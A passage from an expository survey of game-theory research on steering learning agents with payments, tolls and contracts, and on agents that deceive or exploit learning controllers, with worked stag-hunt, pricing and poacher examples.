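*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) extends this reasoning to any game with a finite number of players and actions. The controller, called a mediator, knows the game, whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It also knows a limit $R(T)$ on each player's total regret over $T$ rounds, where $R(T)/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The target is an equilibrium in which each player takes one definite action. In each round, before the players choose, the controller sets payments that depend on everyone's actions. It can pay players but not fine them.

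Steering succeeds if two quantities go to zero as the number of rounds grows. One is the average payment that each player receives. The other is the distance between how often each outcome has occurred and how often it would occur at the target, added up over all outcomes. Offers that no player collects do not count as payments, so the stag bonus can be large and still cost almost nothing.

For games in which everyone moves once, the payment to player $i$ is

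$$p_i = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if everyone plays the target,}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if } i \text{ plays the target and someone else does not,}\\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ does not play the target.}\end{cases}$$

Like the stag bonus, the 1 protects a player who follows the target while others do not. It is large enough for any game because no payoff exceeds 1. The small extra payment $\alpha$ is needed when an equilibrium leaves a player indifferent between the target action and another one, since a no-regret learner could then play either. Adding $\alpha$ makes the target action better by at least $\alpha$ whatever the others do.

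The size of $\alpha$ involves a trade-off. A player who departs from the target in a share $\delta$ of rounds loses at least $\alpha\delta$ per round compared with always playing it, and this loss cannot exceed her average regret. A larger $\alpha$ therefore means fewer departures, but the controller pays $\alpha$ to everyone in every round once they comply. Zhang and colleagues balance the two by setting $\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon = 4nR(T)/T$ and $n$ is the number of players. They prove that, once $T$ is large enough for $\alpha$ to be at most 1,

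$$\text{average payment} \le 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{distance from the target} \le 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, both bounds shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, but the bound on total spending grows like $T^{3/4}$. In the stag hunt, this spending bound grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, because the bonus makes stag better by a fixed margin and no $\alpha$ is needed.

A fixed total budget, however large, cannot guarantee success. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a coordination game, and their argument carries over to the stag hunt. Suppose the controller can spend $B$ in total. On any day when its offers leave both-hare an equilibrium, both hunters hunt hare, which adds nothing to their regret. To break that equilibrium, the controller must offer one of them more than 2 for hunting stag alone. On such a day that hunter takes the offer and the other stays on hare. This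 can happen fewer than $B/2$ times before the money runs out, and each time adds only a limited amount of regret. The hunters therefore satisfy the no-regret condition and still hunt hare on all but a finite number of days. (In the proof they also begin with $B^2$ rounds of equilibrium play, so that their regret is within the limit from the start.)

Unlike these hunters, many simple learners would keep choosing stag after the subsidy ended, once it had pushed them past the 2/3 threshold. The impossibility result means only that no fixed budget is enough for every no-regret learner.

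### Games with several moves

In a game with several moves, a player's strategy includes what she would do in situations that never arise. If the controller can observe whole strategies, it can steer players much as before. It pays each player the difference between her actual payoff and what she would have got if everyone else had followed the target. It adds a small bonus for following the target herself and an adjustment that keeps the payment from going negative. The bounds still shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, but they are looser in games that can end in more ways.

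A controller usually sees only the moves that players actually make. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this case no fixed cap on payments per round is enough for all games. Their example is a larger stag hunt with $n$ hunters. Each day, one of $n+1$ equally likely cases occurs. In $n$ of them, one particular hunter goes out alone and gets 1/2 for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. In the remaining case, the hunters choose in turn, starting with a random one. Each gets 1 if all choose stag, but as soon as anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends and nobody gets anything. A hunter never knows which case she is in. Everyone choosing hare is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing stag, which gives each hunter twice as much on average.

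Suppose there are ten hunters and all of them choose hare. The controller could pay a hunter who chooses stag when out alone, but these payments would never stop, because hunters also go out alone in the good equilibrium. It could instead pay a hunter who starts a joint hunt by choosing stag, if the next hunter chooses hare. These payments would stop once everyone chose stag. But each hunter starts a joint hunt on only one day in 110, while she goes out alone on one day in 11 and loses 1/2 by choosing stag then. The payment must therefore be more than ten times that loss, or more than 5. With $n$ hunters it must exceed $n/2$, so any fixed cap is too low for a large enough group.

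If the cap can rise with the number of rounds, steering becomes possible again. The controller pays everyone a small amount when all follow the target, and pays those who followed it a large amount when someone else did not. The bound on average payments shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times before. The payments no longer make the target dominant. Each player's incentive to follow it depends partly on the others moving towards it, so the proof has to show that the players converge on it together.

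The requirements were milder in simulations. Zhang and colleagues steered a standard learning algorithm in benchmark games, including a simplified form of poker. In most of these games, a cap of 8 or less was enough to reach the exact target in a finite number of rounds. They adjusted the small payment during play because the theorem's values were too extreme to be practical.

Some equilibria require players to randomise, and vanishing payments alone cannot steer players to all of these. The controller must also privately recommend an action to each player. Following the recommendation is then a non-random action, so the earlier theorems apply. A controller that starts with only a goal can work out the best equilibrium while steering players towards it. The bounds then shrink like $T^{-1/6}$, if the controller observes whole strategies.

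### Agents who forget

Keeping regret low usually requires accounting for the whole history of play, but people tend to overweight recent experience. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the no-regret assumption with the assumption that agents are "Markovian", meaning that each update depends only on the agent's current policy and the current rewards, as in many standard training algorithms. The controller cannot restart the agents and tries to bring their policies close to a goal by the end of a single run of $T$ steps.

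Suppose first that the controller knows the agents' update rule. Huang and colleagues study agents who shift probability towards actions that do better than their current average. They prove that, given enough steps and a high enough cap on payments, some steering strategy brings such agents as close to the goal as desired, from any starting policy that gives every action some probability. In the proof, payments make each action's reward advantage proportional to $\log(\pi^*/\pi_t)$, where $\pi^*$ is the action's target probability and $\pi_t$ its current one. This makes actions more attractive if the agents play them too rarely and less attractive if they play them too often. The goal need not be an equilibrium, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agents will stay there after the last step.

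If the agents' update rule is unknown, the controller needs a finite list of candidate rules that includes the true one. Huang and colleagues prove that steering is still possible if the controller can identify the true rule with high probability in the early steps and can then reach the goal from wherever those steps have left the agents. If it can always find payments to which agents would respond noticeably differently under each candidate rule, the number of steps needed to identify the true rule grows only logarithmically with the length of the list.

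They tested the method on a stag hunt in which each player gets 5 if both hunt. As in the first example, hunting is worthwhile only when the other player hunts more than two-thirds of the time. The agents learned at an average rate of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the controller had 500 steps. The table shows how often the agents came within 0.01 of the best total payoff, and the average cost.

| Controller | With slow learners | With fast learners |
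|---|---|---|
| Trained for slow learners | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
| Trained for fast learners | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
| Works out the speed while steering | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

Mistaking fast learners for slow ones wastes money, but the opposite mistake usually leads to failure. The controller that infers the agents' learning speed avoids most of the waste and most of the failures. If the agents learned more slowly than either candidate rule assumes, the theorem would not apply, because the true rule would not be among the candidates.

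### Large populations with unknown rewards

The methods so far become impractical with thousands of agents. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) uses mean-field games, which describe a large population of interchangeable agents by the share in each state taking each action. Crowding can change the agents' rewards but not how their actions move them between states. In each round, the controller observes the shares in each state and action, along with a sample of one agent's experience. It does not know in advance what the rewards are or how actions move agents between states.

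The controller has to pay agents to try things it needs to learn about. It keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and steers agents towards the policy that is best under the most favourable of them. The population ends up where the controller wants it if that model is right, and otherwise the new data help to rule the model out. The controller considers a new target only when its data on some state-action pair have doubled, so the number of changes grows only logarithmically with $T$.

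Because the target changes, the ordinary no-regret condition is too weak. An agent who did very well early on could ignore the controller for a long stretch and still have low regret overall. Widmer and colleagues therefore require low regret over every interval of rounds, which some simple algorithms achieve. They prove that if agents use one of these algorithms, online gradient descent, and earn nothing except the controller's payments, the cumulative distance from the best outcome grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. The average distance therefore goes to zero, and so does the average payment.

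When agents also have rewards of their own, the controller may have to keep paying them, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Widmer and colleagues compare the controller's spending with a baseline that tops up every option to the same maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1, and a driver gets 0.6 from route A and 0.9 from route B. The baseline adds 0.4 to A and 0.1 to B, which makes the driver indifferent, so a small extra reward can steer her. The theorem guarantees only that spending beyond the baseline averages out to zero. The controller still pays 0.4 every round to keep the driver on route A, although a little over 0.3 would make her prefer it. They acknowledge that cheaper schemes may exist.

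### Tolls that change more slowly than drivers

A controller that can charge agents as well as pay them need not bear this cost. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2025), Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues study an operator that repeatedly adjusts charges or subsidies while players adapt. At step $k$ it updates the charge $p_k$ by

$$p_{k+1} = (1-\beta_k)\,p_k + \beta_k\, e(x_k),$$

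where $x_k$ is the players' current behaviour, $\beta_k$ is the size of the step and $e(x_k)$ is the externality, the cost that a little more of an activity imposes on everyone else.

In Garrido-Merchán's example of two roads, the first always takes 1 and the second takes $x$, the share of drivers using it. An extra driver on the second road delays the others by a total of $x$, which is the externality. With a toll of $p$ on the second road, drivers settle at $x = 1 - p$, where travel time plus toll is the same on both roads. If the toll starts at 0 and the operator moves it a tenth of the way towards the externality each time, it rises to 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on towards 0.5, where traffic splits evenly, which is optimal. The operator needs to know how traffic affects travel time, but not how the drivers learn.

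Maheshwari and colleagues prove that a toll adjusted by their update rule can come to rest only at the social optimum. An operator who instead adjusts charges in whatever direction seems to reduce total cost may get stuck elsewhere, and they give a two-road example in which nearly all the resting points are inefficient. The proof requires every charge to produce exactly one equilibrium, which excludes the stag hunt. It also requires a strictly convex social cost, roughly one that has a single lowest point and rises ever more steeply away from it.

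Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the process reaches the resting point, at least from nearby starting points, if players would settle into equilibrium under any fixed charge, the resting point is stable when players respond fully to each charge, and charges and behaviour stay within bounds. The proof also requires the operator's steps to shrink faster than the players'. If the players' steps shrink like $k^{-0.6}$ and the operator's like $k^{-0.9}$, then after 1,000 updates the operator's steps are about an eighth as large as the players'. This corresponds to the slow outer loop in two-level training. An operator who follows the schedule strictly will therefore respond less and less to changes in demand.

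### Contracts over many steps

Sometimes a controller cannot see what agents do, so it can reward only results. Economists call a schedule of payments for results a contract, and the party that offers it the principal. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) study contracts in a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In each state the principal offers a contract, the agent sees it and takes an action the principal cannot see, and the outcome determines the payment and the next state.

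In their example, an agent can work at a cost of 0.8 or idle for free. Work succeeds with probability 0.9 and idling with probability 0.1, and a success is worth 14/9, about 1.56, to the principal. If the principal pays $b$ for success, the agent works when $0.9b - 0.8 \ge 0.1b$, so the principal must pay at least 1 to get the agent to work. Paying exactly 1 earns the principal 0.5 on average and the agent 0.1. Paying nothing earns the principal about 0.16.

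Now suppose they do this twice. A principal that can bind itself in advance could threaten to pay nothing in the second round if the first fails. The agent would then have future earnings of 0.1 at stake, so a first payment of 0.9 would be enough, and the principal's total would rise from 1.00 to about 1.06. But after a failure, the principal would do better to pay 1 than to carry out its threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats because each side's policy must be the best from every state onwards, including states the players were not expected to reach.

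Ivanov and colleagues seek a subgame-perfect equilibrium, partly because they consider it more realistic, even though it can earn the principal less than the best commitment would. It is also easier to learn, because each side can solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem while the other's policy stays fixed. To find the best commitment, the principal would instead have to wait through long periods with little feedback while the agent adapts.

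Their algorithm alternates between the two. For a task with $T$ steps, they prove that if the algorithm solves each problem exactly, it reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most $T+1$ iterations. The agent's last decision has no future consequences, so the first iteration gets the last contract right. The second iteration then gets the second-to-last contract right, and so on back to the first step.

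Learned solutions are only approximate, and small errors in a contract can greatly reduce the principal's gain. In the example above, paying 0.99 instead of 1 makes the agent idle and cuts the principal's gain from 0.5 to 0.06, while paying 1.01 cuts it only to 0.49. Ivanov and colleagues therefore suggest small extra payments, which they call nudging, and prove a limit on the principal's loss when it uses them. On randomly generated decision trees, their learned contracts came within 1–2% of the best possible result even without nudging.

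With several agents, as in the stag hunt, learning may lead to an equilibrium other than the one the principal prefers. The convergence proof still holds if the agents always settle on the preferred one, but Ivanov and colleagues see no reason to expect this of agents that learn separately. They therefore require contracts that make the recommended behaviour dominant for each agent.

They tested this in the Coin Game, in which two players on a 7×7 grid get a reward of 1 for collecting a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for one of the other player's. They trained the contracts, then trained new agents from scratch under them. These agents did nearly as well as fully cooperative ones and followed the principal's recommendations in 80–90% of states. The payments came to just over 30% of the players' total reward. Setting payments at a fixed percentage of that reward, with the same total spending,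 worked much less well. The players could occasionally gain a little by departing from the recommendations, so the contracts only approximated the dominance Ivanov and colleagues were aiming for. On a smaller grid, the method needed a form of nudging to work well.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Huang and colleagues cite several studies of recency bias, and some evidence that models based only on the latest experience fit people's behaviour well in certain situations. This casts doubt on no-regret learning as a description of people, but it matters less for the simplest steering schemes. A hunter who remembers only yesterday might choose whatever would have paid more then. With the 2.5 bonus, stag would have paid more whatever the other hunter did, so he hunts stag from the second day on. Forgetting matters more in games with several moves and limited observation, where the payments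 cannot make the target dominant.

People may also ignore small differences in pay. The general steering theorem keeps average payments low by making $\alpha$ small, so someone who ignores a bonus of half a percent may never settle on the target.

The experiments by Zhang, Huang, Ivanov and their colleagues used learning programs as agents, not people or language models. A language model with fixed weights can adapt only through the record of play it receives, and its training alone does not ensure low regret in an unfamiliar game. An operator who knows what an agent's other actions would have earned can calculate the agent's past regret from logs, but low past regret does not guarantee low regret under new payments.

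The guaranteed rates are slow. For two players whose regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$, the general theorem guarantees only that, after a million rounds, average payments are at most 18% of the payoff range and at most 9% of rounds are away from the target. Guaranteeing average payments below 1% takes about 100 billion rounds, or more than three years at a thousand rounds a second. These are worst-case figures, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants. The stag hunt bound is much better because the margin is fixed. The general convergence theorem for the slowly changing tolls gives no rate.

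The steering theorem also assumes the players are learners who respond to payments, not far-sighted agents who might hold out to be paid for longer.

These results leave the choice of target to whoever runs the controller. Maheshwari and colleagues minimise a social cost, but the operator decides what counts as a cost. Ivanov and colleagues' principal maximises its own reward after payments, and in the Coin Game they defined that reward to reflect the players' welfare. To prove that some targets require recommendations, Zhang and colleagues even use a controller whose goal is to minimise the players' welfare.

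In the stag hunt, steering towards the worse equilibrium is easier. Suppose both hunters already hunt stag, and a controller promises 1.5 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. Hunting hare then yields 3.5 rather than 3 if the other hunts stag, and 2 rather than 0 if the other hunts hare, so it is the dominant strategy. Once both have switched, each is worse off by 1 every day and the controller pays nothing, so an auditor who looked only at its current spending would not detect the intervention.

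## Theory: who can exploit whom when controller and agents both learn

A pricing program offers a good to the same buyer every day for 100 days. The buyer values the good at 10. The program charges 8, but if the buyer refuses on $k$ days in a row, it permanently drops the price to 4. A buyer who accepts 8 from the start gains 2 a day, or 200 in total. A buyer who holds out gains nothing for $k$ days and 6 a day after that, or $6(100-k)$ in total. If $k$ is 10, the buyer gains 540 by holding out, and the seller's revenue falls from 800 to 360. Holding out is still better for the buyer than accepting 8 at $k = 66$, where the buyer gains 204, but not at $k = 67$, where the buyer gains 198.

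Slow updating therefore protects the seller, but it can also lose revenue. A buyer who really values the good at 5 will never pay 8, so with $k = 67$ the seller misses 67 sales at 4 each, a loss of 268, before it reaches a price this buyer accepts. The necessary delay also grows with the length of the relationship, because holding out pays whenever $k$ is less than two-thirds of the total number of days. Over 1,000 days, the program would have to wait for 667 refusals before lowering its price.

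A myopic buyer would accept 8, since a gain of 2 is better than nothing. This buyer is far-sighted and gives up that gain now to change what the program charges later. Holding out would achieve nothing if the price stayed at 8 whatever the buyer did.

### Passing for another type of agent

The buyer who holds out behaves exactly as a buyer with a lower value would. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of manipulation, in which an agent consistently acts as if it had different payoffs. In the paper's main example, a ranger service can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher's payoffs depend on black-market prices, which the rangers do not know. The rangers consider two types of poacher, A and B, equally likely.

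| | Rangers | Poacher, type A | Poacher, type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol 1, attack 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Patrol 1, attack 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Patrol 2, attack 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Patrol 2, attack 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a known type A, the rangers do best by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time. The poacher then averages 0 in either area, so the rangers can get him to choose area 1 by shifting the patrols very slightly, and they average 0.5. Against a known type B, the rangers split their time evenly and average 0. If both types behave honestly, the rangers can tell them apart by how they respond to different patrols, and the rangers average 0.25 overall.

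But type A can gain by pretending to be type B. If he responds to every patrol as type B would, the rangers see only type B behaviour and settle on an even split. He then averages 1 instead of 0 by attacking area 1, and the rangers average 0.

The rangers can stop this deception without detecting it. When the poacher looks like type B, they patrol area 1 slightly more than half the time, so that a real type B prefers to attack area 2. This lowers their payoff against type B by about 0.005. But a type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must now attack area 2, where he averages −1/3, so he does better by being honest. (Gan and colleagues give −1, but their payoffs yield −1/3, and the conclusion is the same.) The rangers average 0.2475, almost as much as if nobody could deceive them.

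Ignoring deception can hurt the leader far more. In another of their examples, a leader tailors its policy to each apparent type, but one type always imitates the other, so the leader's payoff can be arbitrarily close to zero. Using the same policy for everyone would give it an average payoff of 0.5.

Deception can also help both sides. Suppose the leader in the earlier prisoner's dilemma has to commit first. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too and both get 1. If the follower acts as though mutual cooperation were worth slightly more than 4 to it, it will cooperate with a leader that nearly always cooperates. The leader therefore commits to doing so, and both get about 3. (In the version that Gan and colleagues give, the follower exaggerates more. That works only if the leader cannot randomise, since a leader that can would cooperate just half the time.)

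Gan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy that accounts for deception is NP-hard in general. Without deception, the leader can solve for each type separately in polynomial time. The problem becomes tractable again if the leader may choose its policy for each type by lottery and requires honesty to be best for every type.

### How far an agent can push the controller

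The poacher could imitate only one other type, but Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower invent any payoffs. In a version of their example, an agent can join a service worth 1 to it or stay out, which is worth 0.1. The controller decides how often to charge those who join a fee of 1. If it knows the agent's payoffs, it charges 90% of the time, the highest rate at which joining is no worse for the agent than staying out. The controller then averages 0.9 and the agent 0.1.

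Now suppose the agent acts as if staying out were worth 0.99, so it refuses to join whenever the chance of a fee is above 1%. The controller's best policy is then to charge 1% of the time. The agent's real average rises to 0.99 and the controller's falls to 0.01.

Birmpas and colleagues work out exactly which outcomes an agent can bring about in this way. Let $u_L(x,j)$ be the controller's payoff when it uses policy $x$ and the agent responds with action $j$. The controller's maximin payoff is the most it can be sure of if the agent always responds in the way that is worst for the controller:

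$$M = \max_x \min_j u_L(x,j).$$

The agent can invent payoffs that lead the controller to any outcome $(x,j)$ with $u_L(x,j) \ge M$, but to no others, and it can compute these payoffs in polynomial time.

The agent cannot push the controller's payoff below $M$, because the controller would switch to its maximin policy. To bring about any outcome that gives the controller more than $M$, the agent in effect threatens to respond to every policy except $x$ in the way that most hurts the controller. These threats may reveal that the agent is pretending, because there may be no consistent set of payoffs that would produce them. Much of the proof shows that some consistent set of payoffs always leads to the same outcome. To construct one, Birmpas and colleagues make some of the agent's pretended payoffs the exact opposite of the controller's. If several policies would then be equally good for the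 controller, the agent can adjust the payoffs so that only one is best, at an arbitrarily small loss to itself.

Whether the controller ends up at its maximin payoff depends on what the agent wants. In the fee example, the agent gains whatever the controller loses, so it pushes the controller almost to its maximin payoff of 0. In a stag hunt, the controller's maximin payoff is 2, from hunting hare, but an agent who wants both players to hunt stag has no reason to push the controller below 3. Security games are a bad case for the controller, which plays the defender. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, under mild assumptions, an attacker's best deception is always to act as if it wanted only to harm the defender, which leaves the defender with its maximin payoff. That payoff can be lower than what the defender would get in a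 Nash equilibrium, without committing to anything.

The maximin payoff gives the controller the strongest kind of guarantee, because it holds whatever the agents do and the controller can calculate it using only its own payoffs.

These results assume that the agent knows the controller's payoffs, which a real agent often would not. Chen and colleagues prove that the agent can learn what it needs by acting out a series of invented payoffs and observing how the controller responds. For example, if the agent pretends that one action is always best for it, it learns from the controller's response which policy works best against that action. It can then find out which of two outcomes the controller prefers by pretending that a second action is equally attractive against one particular policy. The number of experiments needed to find the best deception grows only polynomially with the size of the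 description of the controller's payoffs.

The proof assumes that the controller treats each experiment as a new agent and responds optimally to it. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic on platforms where one person can easily open many accounts. Once the agent has found the best deception, it behaves consistently, so the deception is almost impossible to detect from behaviour alone. The proof also assumes that the agent can check whether a given outcome is among the controller's best. Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when several outcomes are equally good for the controller and the agent sees only the one the controller picks.

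### Exploiting agents who follow averages

A far-sighted controller can exploit learning agents in much the same way. The benchmark in this research is the Stackelberg value, the highest average payoff a player can get by committing to a fixed policy, possibly a randomized one, when the other player responds as well as possible. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that under mild assumptions a player can always get about this much against a no-regret learner by playing the fixed policy long enough for the learner to adapt to it.

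The controller can get more against many common learners. Deng and colleagues consider "mean-based" learners, which rarely play an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below the best. These include exponential weights, a standard algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards actions with higher past payoffs. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains the weakness with a game in which the controller chooses Up or Down and the agent chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell of the table gives the agent's payoff, then the controller's.

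| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Down | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The controller wants to play Down while the agent plays Right, but no fixed policy achieves this profitably. If the controller plays Up less than half the time, the agent does best with Middle and the controller gets −2. If it plays Up between half and about 91% of the time, the agent plays Right, but the controller's losses on Up outweigh its gains on Down. If it plays Up more often, the agent plays Left and the controller gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

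Now let the controller play Up for 500 rounds, then Down for 500. For simplicity, suppose the agent always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The table shows what each action would have earned in total by that point.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| After round 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| After round 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The agent plays Left for the first 550 rounds, until losses cancel the gains Left built up during the Up period. It then plays Right to the end, because Middle's losses from the first half keep Middle's total below zero. The controller earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 900 in total, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game instead of 0. An agent using exponential weights would switch more gradually, but the result is similar.

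The agent's learning regret is zero because no single action, played throughout the game, would have beaten its total of 0. It earned 50 in the Up period, lost 50 in the next 50 rounds and got 0 after that. Yet on each of the 450 rounds when it played Right, it would have earned 1 by playing Middle instead. These missed gains don't produce regret because playing Middle throughout would also have lost 500 earlier on.

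A seller can similarly exploit a buyer who bids with a mean-based algorithm. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues in which the buyer's value for a good changes from round to round. The seller can extract nearly all of that value by changing the auction over time. If values were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the seller would earn about 50 a round, twice the revenue from the best fixed price.

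Deng and colleagues also identify two cases in which the controller cannot beat its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The first is a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so an agent with low regret limits what the controller can win. The second is a game in which the agent has only two actions, such as a hunter choosing between stag and hare. With two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, which protects the agent in any finite game of this kind.

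### Why low swap regret protects a single learner

Swap regret measures how much more an agent could have earned by replacing each action it played with the best alternative for those same rounds. The agent in the example has a swap regret of 450, which is what it would have gained by playing Middle whenever it played Right. An agent that kept its swap regret low would judge Right only by the rounds in which it played Right. Soon after switching to Right, it would find that Middle did better in those rounds and move to Middle. The controller would then get −2 a round instead of 2.

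The general proof follows the same idea. Sort the rounds into groups by the agent's action. If the agent has no swap regret, its action in each group is a best response to the controller's average behaviour in that group. The controller could have got the same average payoff by committing to that behaviour, so in no group can it do better than its Stackelberg value $V$. If a little swap regret $r$ per round remains, Hartline shows that the controller's average payoff is at most

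$$V + C\,r,$$

where $C$ depends on the game but not on the length of play.

$C$ can be very large. In one of Hartline's examples, the controller gets 1 if it plays Up and the agent plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets a small amount $\epsilon$ if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, but an agent with swap regret $r$ may let the controller average up to $r/\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a swap regret of 0.005 could give the controller 0.5 a round. An agent that is nearly indifferent between its actions loses little by choosing the wrong one, even when the choice matters a lot to the controller.

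Agents can achieve low swap regret with a method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour. It runs one ordinary learner for each action and gives each learner a share of the feedback that depends on how often the agent plays that learner's action. With $k$ actions, the best bound that Hartline gives for swap regret is $\sqrt{k}$ times the bound for ordinary regret. An agent with ten actions would therefore need about ten times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

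The protection also depends on the type of game. Hartline notes that when players have private information, or when a game involves several moves, agents must meet stronger conditions than low swap regret to be protected. Many settings where people would use a learned controller, such as taxation over several years, have both features.

### When the controller is the learner

In these theorems one side learns and the other plans ahead, and either side could be the controller. A far-sighted agent may exploit a controller that retrains on recent behaviour. If the controller had three or more policies to choose from and favoured whichever had the best average record, an agent could use the same trick as in the game of Up and Down. A controller with low swap regret would avoid this, but it might still do much worse than it would with a fixed rule.

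The pricing program shows why. Suppose it learns which of two prices, 8 or 4, earns more, while the buyer decides each day the most it will pay. If the buyer never pays more than 4, a price of 8 earns nothing and a price of 4 earns 4, so any no-regret program will settle on 4. The buyer then gains 6 a day. This is the buyer's Stackelberg value, so the theorem of Deng and colleagues holds, and the program may have no swap regret. But 6 is also the most the buyer could gain with these two prices.

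If the seller instead fixed the price at 8, a buyer who responded to it would pay 8, and the seller would earn twice as much. A controller that adapts to an agent's behaviour gives up the advantage of committing first, and an agent patient enough to keep up a fixed pattern gains it. In two-level training, the controller changes more slowly than the agents, but it keeps this advantage only as long as the agents do not plan across its updates.

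### Several learners at once

Most controllers govern more than one agent, but the protection that swap regret gives to one learner does not extend to a group. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. Two agents and a controller each choose 0 or 1. Each agent gets 1 if it matches the controller, and the controller gets 1 if the agents choose differently. Both agents run the same version of Blum and Mansour's algorithm, so they always have the same probability $p$ of choosing 1, but each draws independently. They disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one-half.

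The controller can keep $p$ close to one-half by alternating 0, 1, 0, 1. Neither choice gets more than one round ahead, so the agents disagree in about half of all rounds. If the controller tosses a fair coin every round, one side gets ahead by chance. Both agents then lean towards that side and disagree less often. Any other fixed mix of 0 and 1 moves $p$ further from one-half. Alternating therefore beats every fixed policy, and the advantage persists as the game goes on.

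The advantage in this example is small. The proof guarantees only about 0.00001 a round, and a rough calculation from its formulas suggests that the agents would disagree about 48.5% of the time if the controller tossed a coin, compared with 50% if it alternated. The benchmark also differs from the one in the earlier theorems. Collina and colleagues call a group of learners manipulable if the controller can do better by changing its behaviour over time than by using the best fixed policy against the same learners. The agents do not lose from the manipulation here, since each matches the controller about half the time in either case.

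The example does show that a controller may have a reason to vary its behaviour strategically even if every agent has low swap regret. Collina and colleagues argue that agents benefit from removing this reason, because a controller that gains nothing from such tactics is much easier to deal with. They are thinking of sellers on a platform whose owner has more data than the sellers do and has aims the sellers do not fully know.

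They also construct algorithms that keep each agent's swap regret low and together leave the controller nothing to gain by varying its behaviour. In every round, the agents must compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game in which the controller is treated as if it were trying to push the record of play further from the target. The distance from the target shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The agents must all follow the same procedure and know one another's payoffs, but they need not know the controller's. With an additional test, an agent can detect when another agent's departure from the procedure is harming it and switch to an ordinary low-swap-regret algorithm.

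Computing a Nash equilibrium every round is impractical in large games, and a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. Collina and colleagues prove that any efficient method for protecting several independent learners in all games could also be used to find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently, which most computer scientists consider impossible. Particular kinds of game may be easier. For repeated auctions of a single item, earlier researchers found efficient bidding algorithms that leave the seller with no more than the revenue of Myerson's auction.

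### Delay, pooling and limited budgets

Waiting for 67 refusals protected the seller over 100 days, but a longer relationship required a longer wait. A fixed wait is enough if the buyer cares less about the distant future. Suppose each day's gains count for only 90% as much as the previous day's. The buyer then gains by holding out for $k$ days only if $0.9^k$ is more than a third, which limits the holdout to ten days even if the relationship never ends.

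The same reasoning gives a bound for any controller that waits $D$ rounds before using what it observes. If an agent values each round at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and its payoffs vary within a range of size 1, the most it can gain later by misbehaving now is

$$\gamma^{D} + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a delay of 50 rounds, this bound is about 0.05. Misbehaviour is then not worthwhile if the agent loses more than a twentieth of the range by it. Every 22 extra rounds of delay reduce the bound about tenfold. Over a million rounds, the controller loses very little by waiting 50.

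This works because the controller is more patient than the agent. According to Chen and colleagues, Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) used a similar difference in patience to get truthful responses from far-sighted agents. Chen and colleagues themselves study something closer to the reverse, where a patient agent experiments until it knows how to exploit a less patient controller. A company that runs trading or bidding software for years may be just as patient as the platform it deals with, and then delay gives little protection.

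A controller can also reduce each agent's influence by pooling data. Suppose the seller has 1,000 buyers, charges them all the same price, and lowers it from 8 in proportion to how many refuse, down to 4 if everyone does. One buyer who refuses on the first day loses a gain of 2 and lowers the price by 0.004, which would save that buyer only about 0.4 even if it lasted for the remaining 99 days. A price based on that buyer's own behaviour would reward the refusal far more. But pooling does not protect against a coordinated group, such as drivers who log off together to raise fares. If all 1,000 buyers refuse on the first day, each loses 2 and then saves 4 a day.

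*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) examines how much damage manipulation can do when the agent's capacity for it is limited, rather than how to make it unprofitable. In the model, a controller estimates an agent's private type from noisy observations of the agent's actions and uses the estimate to set incentives. The agent may act against its immediate interest to shift the estimate.

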